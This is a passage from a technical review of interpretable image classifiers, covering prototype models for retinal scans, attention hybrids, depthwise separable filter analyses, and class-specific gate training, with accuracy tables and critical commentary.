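Proto-BagNet also lets each prototype contribute only to its own class. It averages each prototype's five best matches instead of keeping only the best one, because a diseased retina often has several lesions. A penalty keeps the similarity maps sparse, as in sparse BagNet. Another loss term pushes the prototypes apart, because in early versions several were copies of the same patch.

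Djoumessi and colleagues trained the models to detect drusen, small fatty deposits under the retina that are typical of age-related macular degeneration. Most drusen fit inside a single patch. Training and validation used 34,962 OCT scans, and the test set had 250 healthy scans and 248 with drusen. Proto-BagNet had five prototypes for each of the two classes.

| Model | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Test AUC | Drusen scans missed in test |
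|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 0.999 | 2 |
| BagNet | 99.0% | 98.8% | 0.999 | 6 |
| ProtoPNet | 98.7% | 99.8% | 0.999 | 1 |
| Proto-BagNet | 97.8% | 96.8% | 0.992 | 15 |

(The last column follows from the published share of drusen scans that each model detected.)

Djoumessi and colleagues call these results comparable, but Proto-BagNet missed 15 diseased scans where ProtoPNet missed one. The extra misses probably come from combining prototypes with small patches, or from the added constraints. ProtoPNet did well with prototypes, and small patches cannot be the main reason because the plain BagNet missed only six scans. Djoumessi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes improve interpretability but reduce accuracy. They also describe drusen detection as a solved task, so the test provides little evidence about performance on harder diagnoses.

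Proto-BagNet's explanations are much more specific than those of ProtoPNet, whose prototypes covered almost the entire retina. An ophthalmologist marked the drusen in 40 test images. On average, 84% of the regions that best matched Proto-BagNet's disease prototypes contained a marked druse, and the figure was 87% for the single best match. The paper does not report this figure for the other three models, or how many drusen the regions missed.

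All five disease prototypes came from areas with drusen. When the ophthalmologist saw them without context, she could describe each one, for instance as "soft drusen" or as drusen with thinning of the layer above. The main gain over sparse BagNet is that a user can learn what the model treats as disease by looking at five small pictures. However, the descriptions come from only one expert. The objection about similarity also still applies, because a small receptive field determines which pixels can affect a match but does not ensure that the match looks right to a person.

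### What the other patches can change

In Proto-BagNet, the similarity at each location depends only on the pixels in its own patch, but it counts towards the class score only if it is among the five highest in the image. Suppose the six best matches for a prototype lie far apart and score 6, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3. The top five average 4.8. If something covers the best match, the sixth replaces it and the average falls by 0.6 to 4.2, although the best match contributed 6/5 = 1.2 to the original average. The similarity map is therefore a reliable record of local resemblance, but a reader cannot use it to work out what would happen without a particular lesion.

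Patches outside the top five contribute nothing, which makes the explanation short. Djoumessi and colleagues checked this by masking everything except the best-matching regions, and the AUC barely changed, from 0.9918 to 0.9916. This is reassuring but expected, since the model excludes the other patches by design and masking them could change its output only by creating new matches or disrupting existing ones. When they also masked the regions matching a disease prototype, the predicted probability of drusen in diseased scans fell by 0.42 on average.

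The five best matches are not necessarily five lesions, either. Neighbouring patches overlap heavily, so several of them may show the same druse.

### OPAL: prototypes with fixed directions

ProtoPNet is complicated to train because its features and prototypes change at the same time, and without extra loss terms several prototypes may represent the same thing. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fixing the prototypes before training begins.

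OPAL gives each class its own five channels, for a total of 1,000 channels across 200 bird species. Each prototype is a direction along one channel, so all the prototypes are at right angles to one another. A 1×1 convolution converts the CNN's features into the 1,000 channels. At every position, a softmax makes the channel values sum to 1, so a high value in one channel means low values in the others. OPAL then takes each channel's highest value across the image and scales the resulting vector, z, to length 1.

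Each class also has a fixed target a, with the value 1/√5 in its own five channels and zero elsewhere. The class score is −‖z − a‖, the negative distance between z and a, so the model predicts the class with the nearest target. This favours evidence from several parts of the object. If all of a class's evidence is in one channel, its similarity to the target is only 45% of what it would be if the same length were spread evenly over the five.

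With ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern CNN, OPAL was more accurate than an ordinary classifier on all five datasets (birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers). On birds, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.6%. Across nine CNNs and these datasets, OPAL matched or beat the ordinary version in 39 of 45 comparisons, with an average gain of 2.9 points. The largest gains came with ResNets, whose ordinary versions were surprisingly weak. ResNet-50 reached only 72.6% on cropped birds, whereas Chen and colleagues had reached 82.3% with the smaller ResNet-34. Part of the average gain may therefore reflect training settings that did not suit the ordinary ResNets. On ImageNet, OPAL scored 76.1% and the ordinary version 76.7%. Even so, the results are good evidence that this form of prototype need not reduce accuracy.

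The competition between channels matters for the explanations because without it, the five prototypes of a class mostly peaked at the same position. When Carretero and colleagues added the softmax, this overlap fell from 77.3 to 1.7 on birds, on a scale where 100 means that all five coincide. It is less certain that each prototype stands for a stable body part. OPAL scored 50.5 out of 100 for consistency, which measures how reliably a prototype points to the same annotated part in different photographs. One competing model reached 71.2 with help from a separate network that finds parts.

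OPAL also loses some of what made prototypes attractive. Its prototypes are abstract directions, not patches from training images, and the example pictures are patches where a channel responded strongly. Pixels far from a displayed patch can change the response at its peak, because OPAL uses standard CNNs and ResNet-50's receptive field is wider than the whole 224-pixel image. Carretero and colleagues nevertheless call the patch at a channel's peak the exact evidence for its contribution. The final scaling also means that a strong response to another class elsewhere in the image shrinks all the remaining numbers in z. OPAL's boxes show where its channels peak, but no location contributes independently to the class score.

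### Attention at two resolutions

Prototypes do not help with lesions larger than a patch. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens, 2025) addresses such lesions by adding self-attention, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of an image.

Their hybrid first computes a feature map with either BagNet-33 or ResNet-50. The attention step then derives three vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the position's query with the keys of all positions in the same window, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and computes the weighted average of the values. In matrix form this is

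attention = softmax(QKᵀ/α)V

where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and α is a scaling constant. The model does this once on the full feature map and once on a copy at half the resolution, where the same window covers twice the width. With BagNet-33 and a window of 10×10 positions, the features at one location can draw on an area about 105 pixels wide at full resolution and roughly 185 at half resolution, in an image of 512 pixels.

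The model enlarges the coarser result, adds it to the finer one and refines the sum with further convolutions. It then works like sparse BagNet, with an evidence map for each class and, in its sparse versions, the L1 penalty.

Djoumessi and colleagues had the hybrid sort the Kaggle images into five grades of diabetic retinopathy and 34,079 retinal photographs into six stages of macular degeneration. In the table, κ measures agreement with the reference grades beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Swin is a standard vision transformer.

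| Model | Macular degeneration: accuracy | κ | Diabetic retinopathy: accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.2% | 0.899 | 85.7% | 0.815 |
| BagNet | 74.5% | 0.882 | 85.9% | 0.826 |
| Swin | 78.0% | 0.914 | 84.4% | 0.779 |
| ResNet hybrid | 78.6% | 0.906 | 85.4% | 0.830 |
| BagNet hybrid | 76.8% | 0.895 | 86.0% | 0.838 |
| ResNet hybrid, sparse | 78.6% | 0.902 | 84.7% | 0.800 |
| BagNet hybrid, sparse | 77.3% | 0.905 | 85.3% | 0.809 |

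As one would expect, wider context helped most with macular degeneration, whose lesions can be large. Attention raised BagNet's accuracy on this disease by 2.3 points, more than half of the gap between it and ResNet-50. ResNet-50, which already used wide context, gained only 0.4 points. For diabetic retinopathy, which has many small lesions, attention barely changed accuracy with either backbone. But the attention module also increased BagNet's size from 16 million to 63 million weights, so the extra capacity may explain some of its gain.

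Djoumessi and colleagues tested the maps on 81 retinal photographs in which experts had outlined the lesions of diabetic retinopathy. The sparse BagNet hybrid placed its positive evidence on lesions more precisely than any other model in the comparison, including the plain BagNet. The researchers attribute this to attention, but the plain BagNet apparently had no sparsity penalty. In the group's 2023 study, that penalty alone had made BagNet's maps much more precise, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of attention from that of the penalty. The ResNet hybrid's maps were coarser and less precise.

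Another test measured how far the model's confidence fell as the highest-ranked patches were removed one after another. The sparse BagNet hybrid did best for diabetic retinopathy and the sparse ResNet hybrid for macular degeneration. The highlighted regions clearly matter to the decision, but this test does not check whether the value at each location measures that location's own effect.

The values in the hybrid's map still average exactly to the class score, so Djoumessi and colleagues are right that the map comes directly from the model's computation. But because of attention, each value now also depends on other parts of the image. Suppose a lesion extends over two places, A and B, and the map shows 4 at A and 0 at B. If hiding B lowers the value at A to 1, then B was responsible for 3 of those points, even though the map showed 0 there. A doctor could take a zero in BagNet's map to mean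 that the patch added nothing to the score, but a zero in the hybrid's map means only that the model assigned no evidence to that position after combining it with its surroundings.

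## Depthwise separable networks: recognisable filters in every layer

EPU-CNN and BagNet show how the parts of a class score combine, but each part still comes from an ordinary CNN whose filters people cannot interpret. In depthwise separable networks, most filters have simple shapes that people can name, even in the deepest layers, although the class score is no more additive than in a standard network.

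### One filter per channel, then a mixing step

A depthwise separable convolution uses two steps in place of a standard layer's separate grid of weights for every pair of input and output channels. The depthwise step applies one filter Kc to each input channel Xc:

Yc = Kc ∗ Xc

where ∗ means sliding the filter over the channel. The pointwise step then computes each output channel as a weighted sum of these results, position by position:

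Zi = wi1 Y1 + wi2 Y2 + ... + wiC YC

Together, the two steps are equivalent to a standard convolution in which the grid linking input c to output i is wic times Kc. Every output channel therefore receives input c through the same filter, and only the strength and sign of the connection differ.

This restriction greatly reduces the number of weights. With 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3×3 filters, a standard layer has 256 × 256 × 9 = 589,824 weights. The depthwise step has 256 × 9 = 2,304 and the pointwise step has 256 × 256 = 65,536, for a total of 67,840, or 8.7 times fewer. The network uses each weight once per position, so computation falls by the same factor. On a 14×14 feature map, the separable layer needs about 13 million multiplications instead of 116 million.

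Engineers adopted the design for this saving, not to make networks easier to understand. *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 2014 doctoral thesis by Laurent Sifre and notes that it usually reduces accuracy only slightly. The MobileNet family, built for devices with little computing power, made the design popular from 2017. ConvNeXt and other recent CNNs use it with larger filters, often 7×7, which also give a person more to look at.

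### Sorting a million filters

The first layer of a CNN learns filters for edges and colours, but in deeper layers of standard networks, individual filters look like noise. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) found that depthwise filters have recognisable patterns even in deeper layers. They collected more than a million 7×7 and more than a million 5×5 filters from networks trained on ImageNet, leaving out the first layer because it is a standard convolution.

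Babaiee and colleagues subtracted the mean from each filter's weights and scaled the filter to length 1, so that only its shape counted. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input into a short code and rebuild the input from it. The code was a single number between 0 and 1. A longer code would have rebuilt the filters more accurately, but a single number arranges all the shapes along a line that a person can inspect. They decoded 500 evenly spaced codes, looked through the resulting strip of filters, and labelled by hand the stretches that showed a clear pattern.

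They named ten patterns, most of which resemble a difference of Gaussians or one of its derivatives. A Gaussian filter blurs an image using positive weights that are largest at the centre and shrink evenly in all directions. Subtracting a wide Gaussian from a narrow one gives a difference of Gaussians, with a positive centre and a negative ring. The row of weights −1, 2, −1 is a crude one-dimensional version. It gives 0 for an even area such as 5, 5, 5 and 8 for a bright spot such as 5, 9, 5. A filter with a positive centre is called "on-centre", and the "off-centre" version has the signs reversed and picks out dark spots. A first derivative has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, like −1, 0, 1, and responds to edges. A second derivative has a stripe between two stripes of the opposite sign and responds to thin lines. Neuroscientists use the same functions to model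 cells in the visual system of mammals.

The remaining patterns are crosses, which are harder to explain. Adding a vertical and a horizontal Gaussian ridge produces something similar, but the real filters have a stronger centre.

To count how many filters matched a decoded shape, Babaiee and colleagues compared each filter with 10,000 of these shapes and kept the closest. A filter matched if its cosine dissimilarity to that shape was below 0.3 for 7×7 filters or 0.2 for 5×5 filters.

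| Network (7×7 filters) | ImageNet accuracy | Filters matched |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, larger training set | 83.9% | 98.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Large | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Huge | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 82.1% | 95.2% |
| HorNet Tiny | 82.8% | 80.7% |
| MogaNet Small | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| ConvMixer | 80.1% | 56.6% |

The threshold is fairly lenient. After centring, cosine similarity equals correlation, so a dissimilarity of 0.3 corresponds to a correlation of 0.7. At that level, the shape accounts for only about half of the variation in the filter's weights (0.7² = 0.49). But a random 7×7 filter would almost never come this close, so the high percentages reflect a real regularity.

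A less obvious problem is that subtracting the mean can make different filters look alike. The weights 1, 2, 1 form a simple blur. Subtracting their mean, 4/3, leaves −1/3, 2/3, −1/3, which has the same shape as the spot detector −1, 2, −1. Yet on the uniform area 5, 5, 5, the blur gives 20 and the spot detector gives 0. The label "on-centre" can therefore cover both blurs and spot detectors.

Babaiee and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks have more recognisable filters. ConvMixer fits this pattern, since it is the least accurate network and has the fewest matched filters. But in the three ConvNeXtV2 models trained on the standard ImageNet set, the share of matched filters falls from 97.3% to 82.1% as accuracy rises.

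The patterns appear at all depths, but their proportions vary. In ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, on-centre and off-centre filters dominate the early layers, while crosses make up almost all the common patterns in the last. There are exceptions, such as one deep layer of HorNet Tiny in which hardly any filter is recognisable. The autoencoder worked poorly on 3×3 filters, so Babaiee and colleagues sorted those with a simpler clustering method, which produced similar shapes.

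Random samples of filters from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, which use standard convolutions, showed no visible structure. This contrast with depthwise networks holds for single filters but is weaker for whole layers. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, trained a standard VGG network and calculated the main patterns of variation among the filters of each layer. A few simple patterns accounted for most of the variation, and they were nearly the same in every layer after the first, across filter sizes and datasets. Standard filters therefore also seem to be mixtures of a few simple shapes, but the depthwise design makes these shapes visible in individual filters.

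### Do deep filters transfer to other tasks?

*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2025) proposes that some sets of filters suit visual data in general, and that depthwise filters tend towards them whatever the dataset, task or architecture. If so, a network might not need to learn its own filters. The hypothesis goes against the common view that filters become more specialised with depth. That view rests largely on a 2014 experiment by Yosinski and colleagues, who copied layers from a CNN trained on man-made objects into one for natural objects. Accuracy fell as they copied and froze more of the deep layers.

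Babaiee and colleagues repeated the experiment with ConvNeXt Tiny, copying only the depthwise filters and training everything else from scratch. Accuracy on natural objects was 86.9%, the same as without copying. When they scattered the copied filters at random across the layers, accuracy was 86.2%. When they took the filters of the first three layers and repeated them throughout the network, it was again 86.9%.

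However, this test was easier than the one in 2014, which copied standard layers and therefore also copied how they mix channels. ConvNeXt Tiny has 6,624 depthwise filters with 49 weights each, or about 325,000 of its 28 million weights, so nearly 99% of the network could still be trained. Babaiee and colleagues also copied all 49 convolutional layers of a ResNet-50, including their channel mixing, and the network kept 92.5% of its accuracy. Standard filters in a modern network are evidently less specialised than the 2014 result suggested, although they do not transfer perfectly.

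The next test used a smaller model, ConvNeXt Femto, and six datasets, ranging from photographs of food to hand-drawn sketches. A network with copied filters starts with an advantage, so Babaiee and colleagues compared it with one that reused its own filters in a second round of training. On Oxford Pets, which has about 3,700 training photographs of cats and dogs, the network that reused its own filters reached 52.4% accuracy. Filters learned from food raised this by 9.5 percentage points, and filters learned from sketches raised it by 11.5. But filters learned from Oxford Pets lowered accuracy on food by 9.1 points.

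Babaiee and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data matters more than its subject. ImageNet does not fit this pattern well. It is by far the largest dataset, but its filters raised accuracy on the pets by only 3.6 points. Changing the architecture as well did not hurt accuracy, since ConvNeXt Femto reached 55.5% on the pets with filters from a HorNet trained on food.

*CNN Filter DB* (2022), an analysis of 1.4 billion 3×3 filters from hundreds of CNNs, also reports that filters are fairly similar across datasets and tasks, but finds the most specialised ones in the last layers. Both results can be true. Different shapes may be more common in the last layers, as crosses are in ConvNeXtV2, without being necessary for accurate classification.

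### Eight filters instead of thousands

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, looked for the smallest set of shapes that could adequately replace a network's depthwise filters. They started with 50 decoded shapes and replaced every depthwise filter in ConvNeXtV2 Tiny with its closest approximation of the form a·f + b. Here f is one of the shapes, a rescales it, and b is a constant added to all 49 weights. They then removed the shapes one by one, always choosing the one that accuracy depended on least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten shapes were left and then fell steeply. A second search among close variants of those ten reduced the set to eight.

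Four of the eight filters compare neighbouring positions, one for each direction. Two are broader edge filters, one horizontal and one vertical. The other two are a spot filter and a slight blur. These names are approximate. For instance, one of the four comparison filters has a weight of 0.94 next to the centre and −0.23 at the centre, with no other weight larger than 0.12, so it mainly shifts the feature map by one position.

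Babaiee and colleagues tested the eight shapes by putting them into trained networks without retraining, and by training networks in which the shapes stayed frozen from the start. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

| Network | Learned filters | Original accuracy | Eight shapes, no retraining | Trained with eight frozen shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 Pico | 2,944 | 80.3% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
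| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Base | 18,048 | 84.9% | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Large | 27,072 | 85.8% | 81.2% | 85.4% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 76.0% | 81.8% |

The replacement test shows that the learned filters are close to the eight shapes, even in HorNet, which was not used in the search. With eight random shapes instead, the ConvNeXtV2 networks scored about 0.1%, the accuracy expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The match is not exact, since accuracy fell by several points when the eight shapes replaced the learned filters. Eight also slightly understates the number of shapes used, because each replacement blends one of them with a uniform blur. Adding b to all 49 weights has the same effect as adding b times the sum of the inputs under the filter.

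The training test shows what a network needs, and here accuracy fell by at most half a point. The frozen shapes improved accuracy on small datasets. With them, ConvNeXt Femto reached 66.4% on the pets dataset, compared with 36.3% after normal training and 56.0% with filters copied from an ImageNet model. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, accuracy fell from 96.9% to 96.3%.

Three years earlier, Zhang and colleagues had tried something similar with filters from image-processing textbooks. Their small network scored 66.2% on ImageNet with six edge detectors and two blurs in place of its learned depthwise filters, compared with 67.6% when it learned all its filters. They said it was still unclear how the network used the edges.

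### Would random filters do as well?

Success with frozen filters does not prove that their shapes matter, since the rest of the network may be able to adapt to almost any filters. In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) left the spatial filters at their random starting values and trained only the channel mixing. Both a ResNet converted to separable convolutions and ConvMixer were nearly as accurate as when fully trained. Training the spatial filters and freezing the channel mixing instead gave far lower accuracy. Part of the gap may be because the channel mixing has many more weights.

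*The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) offers an explanation. Mixing the outputs of several filters has the same effect as applying a single filter whose weights are mixed in the same way. A network with enough random filters on a channel can therefore use the pointwise step to build whatever filter it needs. ConvMixer has only one filter per channel, so it cannot do this directly, but its channels may carry similar enough information that mixing them has a similar effect.

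These results weaken the transfer experiments as evidence for master keys. If a network can learn to use random filters, it's not surprising that it can use filters from another dataset. The case for the eight shapes is stronger, because a small set gives the network less to choose from. Accuracy dropped considerably when Cazenavette and colleagues gave every channel the same nine random 3×3 filters, and the network failed when the filters passed each channel through unchanged. Some spatial filtering is therefore essential, and a small shared set apparently has to be well chosen. However, nine independent 3×3 filters can in principle be combined to make any other 3×3 filter, so the drop may reflect a difficulty in training. Training a ConvNeXt from the start with eight random frozen filters would test more directly whether the choice matters.

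### Replacing the eight filters with formulas

Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, went on to describe the shapes mathematically. They used scale-space theory, a branch of computer vision that studies images at different levels of blur. From a few requirements, for example that blurring should not create new detail, the theory derives the Gaussian and its derivatives as the natural filters for the first stage of vision. The Gaussian has the form

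g(x, y) = e^(−(x² + y²)/2σ²) / (2πσ²)

where σ sets the width of the blur. Lindeberg and colleagues modelled the edge filters by taking differences between neighbouring values of a blur like this, and fitted the widths to the learned shapes.

Without retraining, ConvNeXtV2 Tiny reached 65.7% accuracy with the best version of these formulas, compared with 76.7% with the original eight shapes, so the formulas miss details that a trained network relies on. But a network trained with the formula-based filters frozen reached 82.5%, compared with 82.7% for the original eight and 82.8% for fully learned filters. This network built on earlier training, since its other weights came from a pretrained network and each channel received the shape closest to its filter in a fully trained one.

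Under that assignment, 4,176 of the 6,624 filters (63%) are slight blurs and 915 (14%) are spot filters. The two broader edge filters account for 859, and the four comparisons between neighbours for the remaining 674. When Lindeberg and colleagues let training adjust the widths, the blurs had an average σ of about 0.8 positions, which gives an adjacent position a little under half the weight of the centre. In most channels, then, the depthwise step does little more than smooth the feature map slightly, so the filters are easy to interpret but not very informative.

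### Readable filters without readable decisions

The depthwise filters probably contain little of what distinguishes one class from another. Choosing one of eight shapes takes three bits, so the choices for all 6,624 channels fit into about 2.5 kilobytes. Most of these choices are also replaceable, since placing the filters at random across the layers lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points once the rest of the network had trained with them in place.

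Guth and Ménard trained a VGG network on ImageNet photographs with randomly assigned labels, which left nothing meaningful to learn about the classes. The filters showed the same main patterns as before, only slightly distorted, so these patterns cannot be what distinguishes cats from dogs.

The differences between classes must therefore lie largely in the pointwise weights, though some may lie in the final classifier and in the few standard convolutions that ConvNeXt keeps in its first layer and between its stages. In the 256-channel layer above, the pointwise step contains 97% of the weights, so the recognisable filters hold only a small share of them.

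A filter deep in the network may have the shape of an edge detector. In the first layer, such a filter would mark edges in brightness. In a deeper layer, its input is a feature map. If that map responds to fur, the filter marks where the fur begins, but the map might instead respond to wheels or to some combination that has no name. The filter's shape is the same in each case, so to know what kind of edge it detects, one has to know how all the earlier layers mixed their channels.

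*Depthwise Convolution is All You Need for Learning Multiple Visual Domains* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study, seems to point the other way. It used network dissection, which counts a unit as a detector for a concept if the places where the unit responds strongly overlap enough with regions that people have labelled with that concept. In three late layers of a separable ResNet, depthwise units matched more concepts than pointwise units did, and more advanced ones, such as wheels and grass. Pointwise units matched only textures, such as dots and honeycombs, and matched nothing in one of the layers.

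A depthwise unit applies one 3×3 filter to one channel. A slight blur or an edge filter cannot turn an arbitrary feature map into a wheel detector, so the channel must already have carried most of the information needed to detect wheels. Network dissection identifies what a unit responds to but does not show which weights produce that response. Smoothing by the depthwise filter might also make a unit's response fit the labelled regions better, although Guo and colleagues did not test this.

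They concluded that images from different fields need their own spatial filters but can share the channel mixing, which is almost the reverse of the master key hypothesis. Their main evidence came from a challenge with ten datasets. Sharing the pointwise weights and adjusting the depthwise filters for each dataset scored 3,507 points, while sharing the depthwise filters instead scored 3,234. This difference comes from the scoring rule, as average accuracy was 77.8% with shared pointwise weights and 77.9% with shared depthwise filters. The clearer advantage of sharing the pointwise weights was that the combined model needed only a quarter as many parameters.

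In their work on transfer, Babaiee and colleagues also tried freezing the pointwise weights and training the rest of the network from scratch. On food photographs, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 63.6%. The frozen weights came from a network trained on the same photographs, so specialisation for a different task cannot explain the drop. Babaiee and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of weights adapt to each other during training, so new depthwise filters work poorly with pointwise weights that are already trained. This would also explain the better results of Guo and colleagues, who started with depthwise filters that had been trained together with the shared pointwise weights and only adjusted those filters. Neither experiment directly shows which pointwise weights distinguish which classes.

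### Trying to read the pointwise weights

Pointwise weights are hard to interpret because they refer to channels, and channels have no fixed meaning. Channel 12 in one network may correspond to channel 200 in another, or to a mixture of several channels. One can compare spatial filters directly because left and right are the same in every network.

For example, suppose one network has a channel for fur and a channel for sky, and the next layer weights them 2 and −1. If the channels respond with 3 and 1, the result is 2×3 − 1×1 = 5. A second network might store the same information in two mixed channels, (fur + sky)/√2 and (sky − fur)/√2. These respond with 2.83 and −1.41, and weights of 0.71 and −2.12 again give 5. The two networks compute the same function, but their weights look unrelated, and neither channel in the second network represents fur or sky alone.

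Guth and Ménard's method removes this obstacle when comparing networks. They show the same images to both and find the rotation A that best converts the first network's responses φ(x) into the second's responses φ′(x), by minimising the average of

‖Aφ(x) − φ′(x)‖²

They then apply the same rotation to the next layer's weights and compare the main directions along which the weights vary. For this they use networks with a fixed set of spatial filters, so only the pointwise weights in the convolutions are learned.

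After alignment, networks trained on different sets of natural images had similar main directions well beyond the first few layers, although the match was weaker than for spatial filters. The learned part of the weights also occupied relatively few directions, and discarding the rest hardly reduced accuracy. Pointwise mixing is therefore more orderly than one might expect from tens of thousands of weights per layer, and there may be less to interpret. But Guth and Ménard acknowledge that these directions, unlike spatial patterns, are hard to visualise or interpret. Their method can show that two networks mix channels in similar ways, but not what a mixture stands for or which class it favours. Training filters to serve particular classes links them to those classes more directly.

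Even if every channel in a network had a known meaning, the channels would still interact. In each block of ConvNeXtV2, two pointwise steps with a non-linear function between them follow the depthwise step. The block also rescales each channel according to how strongly it responds across the whole image compared with the other channels, so covering one corner of a photograph can change the responses in the opposite corner. Naming nearly every depthwise filter in this network may therefore not be enough to determine how much a cat's ear contributed to the score for "cat".

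## Class-specific gates: filters assigned to classes

The shape of a filter does not show which classes it helps to recognise. In a standard CNN, a late filter usually responds to several classes, and each class draws on many filters. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang et al., 2020) calls this filter-class entanglement and considers it one of the main obstacles to understanding CNNs. The paper proposes training the network so that each filter in the last convolutional layer responds to only one or a few classes.

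### What entanglement does

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a filter that responded strongly to dogs (0.92 on a selectivity scale) and weakly to cats (0.31). When the researchers tried to shift the network's answer from "dog" towards "cat" by amplifying every filter associated with cats, including this one, they sometimes made "dog" more likely. Such edits succeeded 58.9% of the time, compared with 76.3% when the researchers amplified only filters whose strongest class was "cat".

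The classes that share a filter may have nothing in common. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), Hesse, Fischer and colleagues found a channel in ResNet-50 that responds to parts of both digital clocks and cauliflowers. They split it in two after training, whereas Liang and colleagues try to prevent such mixtures during training.

Sharing filters across classes also has advantages. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *PICNN* that N filters can form 2^N combinations. Twenty shared filters could therefore represent over a million different concepts, but if each is reserved for one class, they can serve at most twenty classes.

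### The gate matrix

Liang and colleagues add a matrix G with one row per class and one column per filter. Each entry is a gate between 0 and 1 that indicates how far the filter belongs to the class. Here is an invented example with three classes and five filters:

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 | Filter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
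| Car | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Filter 4 serves both cats and dogs, and each of the others serves one class.

During training, images take one of two paths through the network. The standard path is an ordinary CNN. The gated path multiplies each filter's feature map by that filter's gate for the image's true class. Suppose the five filters respond to a photograph of a dog with 2, 6, 1, 5 and 0. Multiplying these by the gates in the "dog" row gives 0, 6, 0, 5 and 0, so the classifier has to recognise the dog from filters 2 and 4 alone.

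The complete loss is

loss = CE(standard) + λ1 CE(gated) + λ2 d(‖G‖, g)

where the first two terms are the cross-entropies of the two paths and ‖G‖ is the sum of all the gates. The function d is zero as long as this sum stays below a limit g and grows once it exceeds g. In the example the gates add up to 5.8. With g = 5.5, training could avoid the penalty by lowering the shared gate from 0.8 to 0.5. After every update, the method divides each column by its largest entry, so each filter always has at least one class with a gate of 1.

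Liang and colleagues alternate between the gated and standard paths during training. The gated path blocks most channels, so its error signal is weak, and the standard path's signal would overwhelm it if both were used at once. On CIFAR-10, one epoch (one pass through the training images) in every three uses the gated path and updates both the gates and the network. The other two use the standard path and update only the network.

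Liang and colleagues remove the gates at test time because they require the true label, which isn't available for a new image. The classifier then receives all five responses to the dog, including the 2 from the "cat" filter and the 1 from a "car" filter. Training encourages these two responses to be small, because the gated and ungated paths share their weights and must produce the same answer.

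### Accuracy and mutual information

Liang and colleagues use mutual information to measure how class-specific the filters become. Here, mutual information is how much knowing a filter's average response reduces the uncertainty about whether an image belongs to a given class. They take each filter's highest value across the classes and average these values over all filters.

On CIFAR-10, a small ResNet-20 classified 91.9% of the images correctly with gated training and 91.7% with standard training. Gated training raised the filters' average mutual-information score from 0.112 to 0.160, or from about a third to about half of the 0.325 that a filter would score if it identified one of the ten classes perfectly. The gate matrix assigned almost every filter to a single class, but the filters were still far from specific to one class each.

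The task for PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, was to distinguish six kinds of animal. Accuracy was 85.2% with gates and 84.5% without, a difference of about 12 images out of 1,700.

On ImageNet, gated training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 67.8%. Liang and colleagues write that their method does not sacrifice accuracy, but a two-point loss on a test set of this size is unlikely to be chance. They report mutual-information scores of 0.626 with gates and 0.551 without. These scores cannot be on the same scale as the others, because an ImageNet class contains only one image in 1,000. That leaves little uncertainty to remove, so the score as defined could not exceed about 0.008. The two scores can at most be compared with each other.

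Each ImageNet class cannot have its own filter in ResNet-18, because the last layer has only 512 filters for 1,000 classes. Based on the published density of the gate matrix, its gates sum to about 820, which is less than one fully open gate per class on average.

### Removing the filters for one class

If the filters for a class are specific to it, the network should be unable to recognise the class without them. Liang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by removing every filter whose gate for "plane" was above 0.5. The gated network could no longer recognise planes. They also removed a similar number of filters from the standard network, the 10% that responded most strongly to planes, and that network still recognised planes. Removing the filters for two classes at once had the same result.

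This is the best evidence that the gates change how the network works rather than just labeling its filters. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the filters that respond most strongly to planes may not be the ones that most affect the "plane" score.

The gates also help describe some errors. When the gated network misclassified an image, the filter responses often resembled the gate rows of two similar classes, such as car and truck or ship and plane. Another variant used fixed gates, with six filters for each class and four more shared by all classes. In this variant, the weights of filters for different classes were about half as correlated as in a standard network.

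### Finding objects and detecting attacks

A filter that responds only to cats should also outline cats better. For each filter, Liang and colleagues enlarged the feature map to the size of the photograph, kept the region with the strongest responses and compared it with the animal's true outline. They measured overlap as the area shared by the two regions divided by the total area they cover. For cats, the overlap averaged 0.47 with gated training and 0.38 with standard training, and it was also higher with gated training for nearly all the other animals. However, the two networks also differed in how many pretrained layers were frozen, so the gates may not explain the whole improvement.

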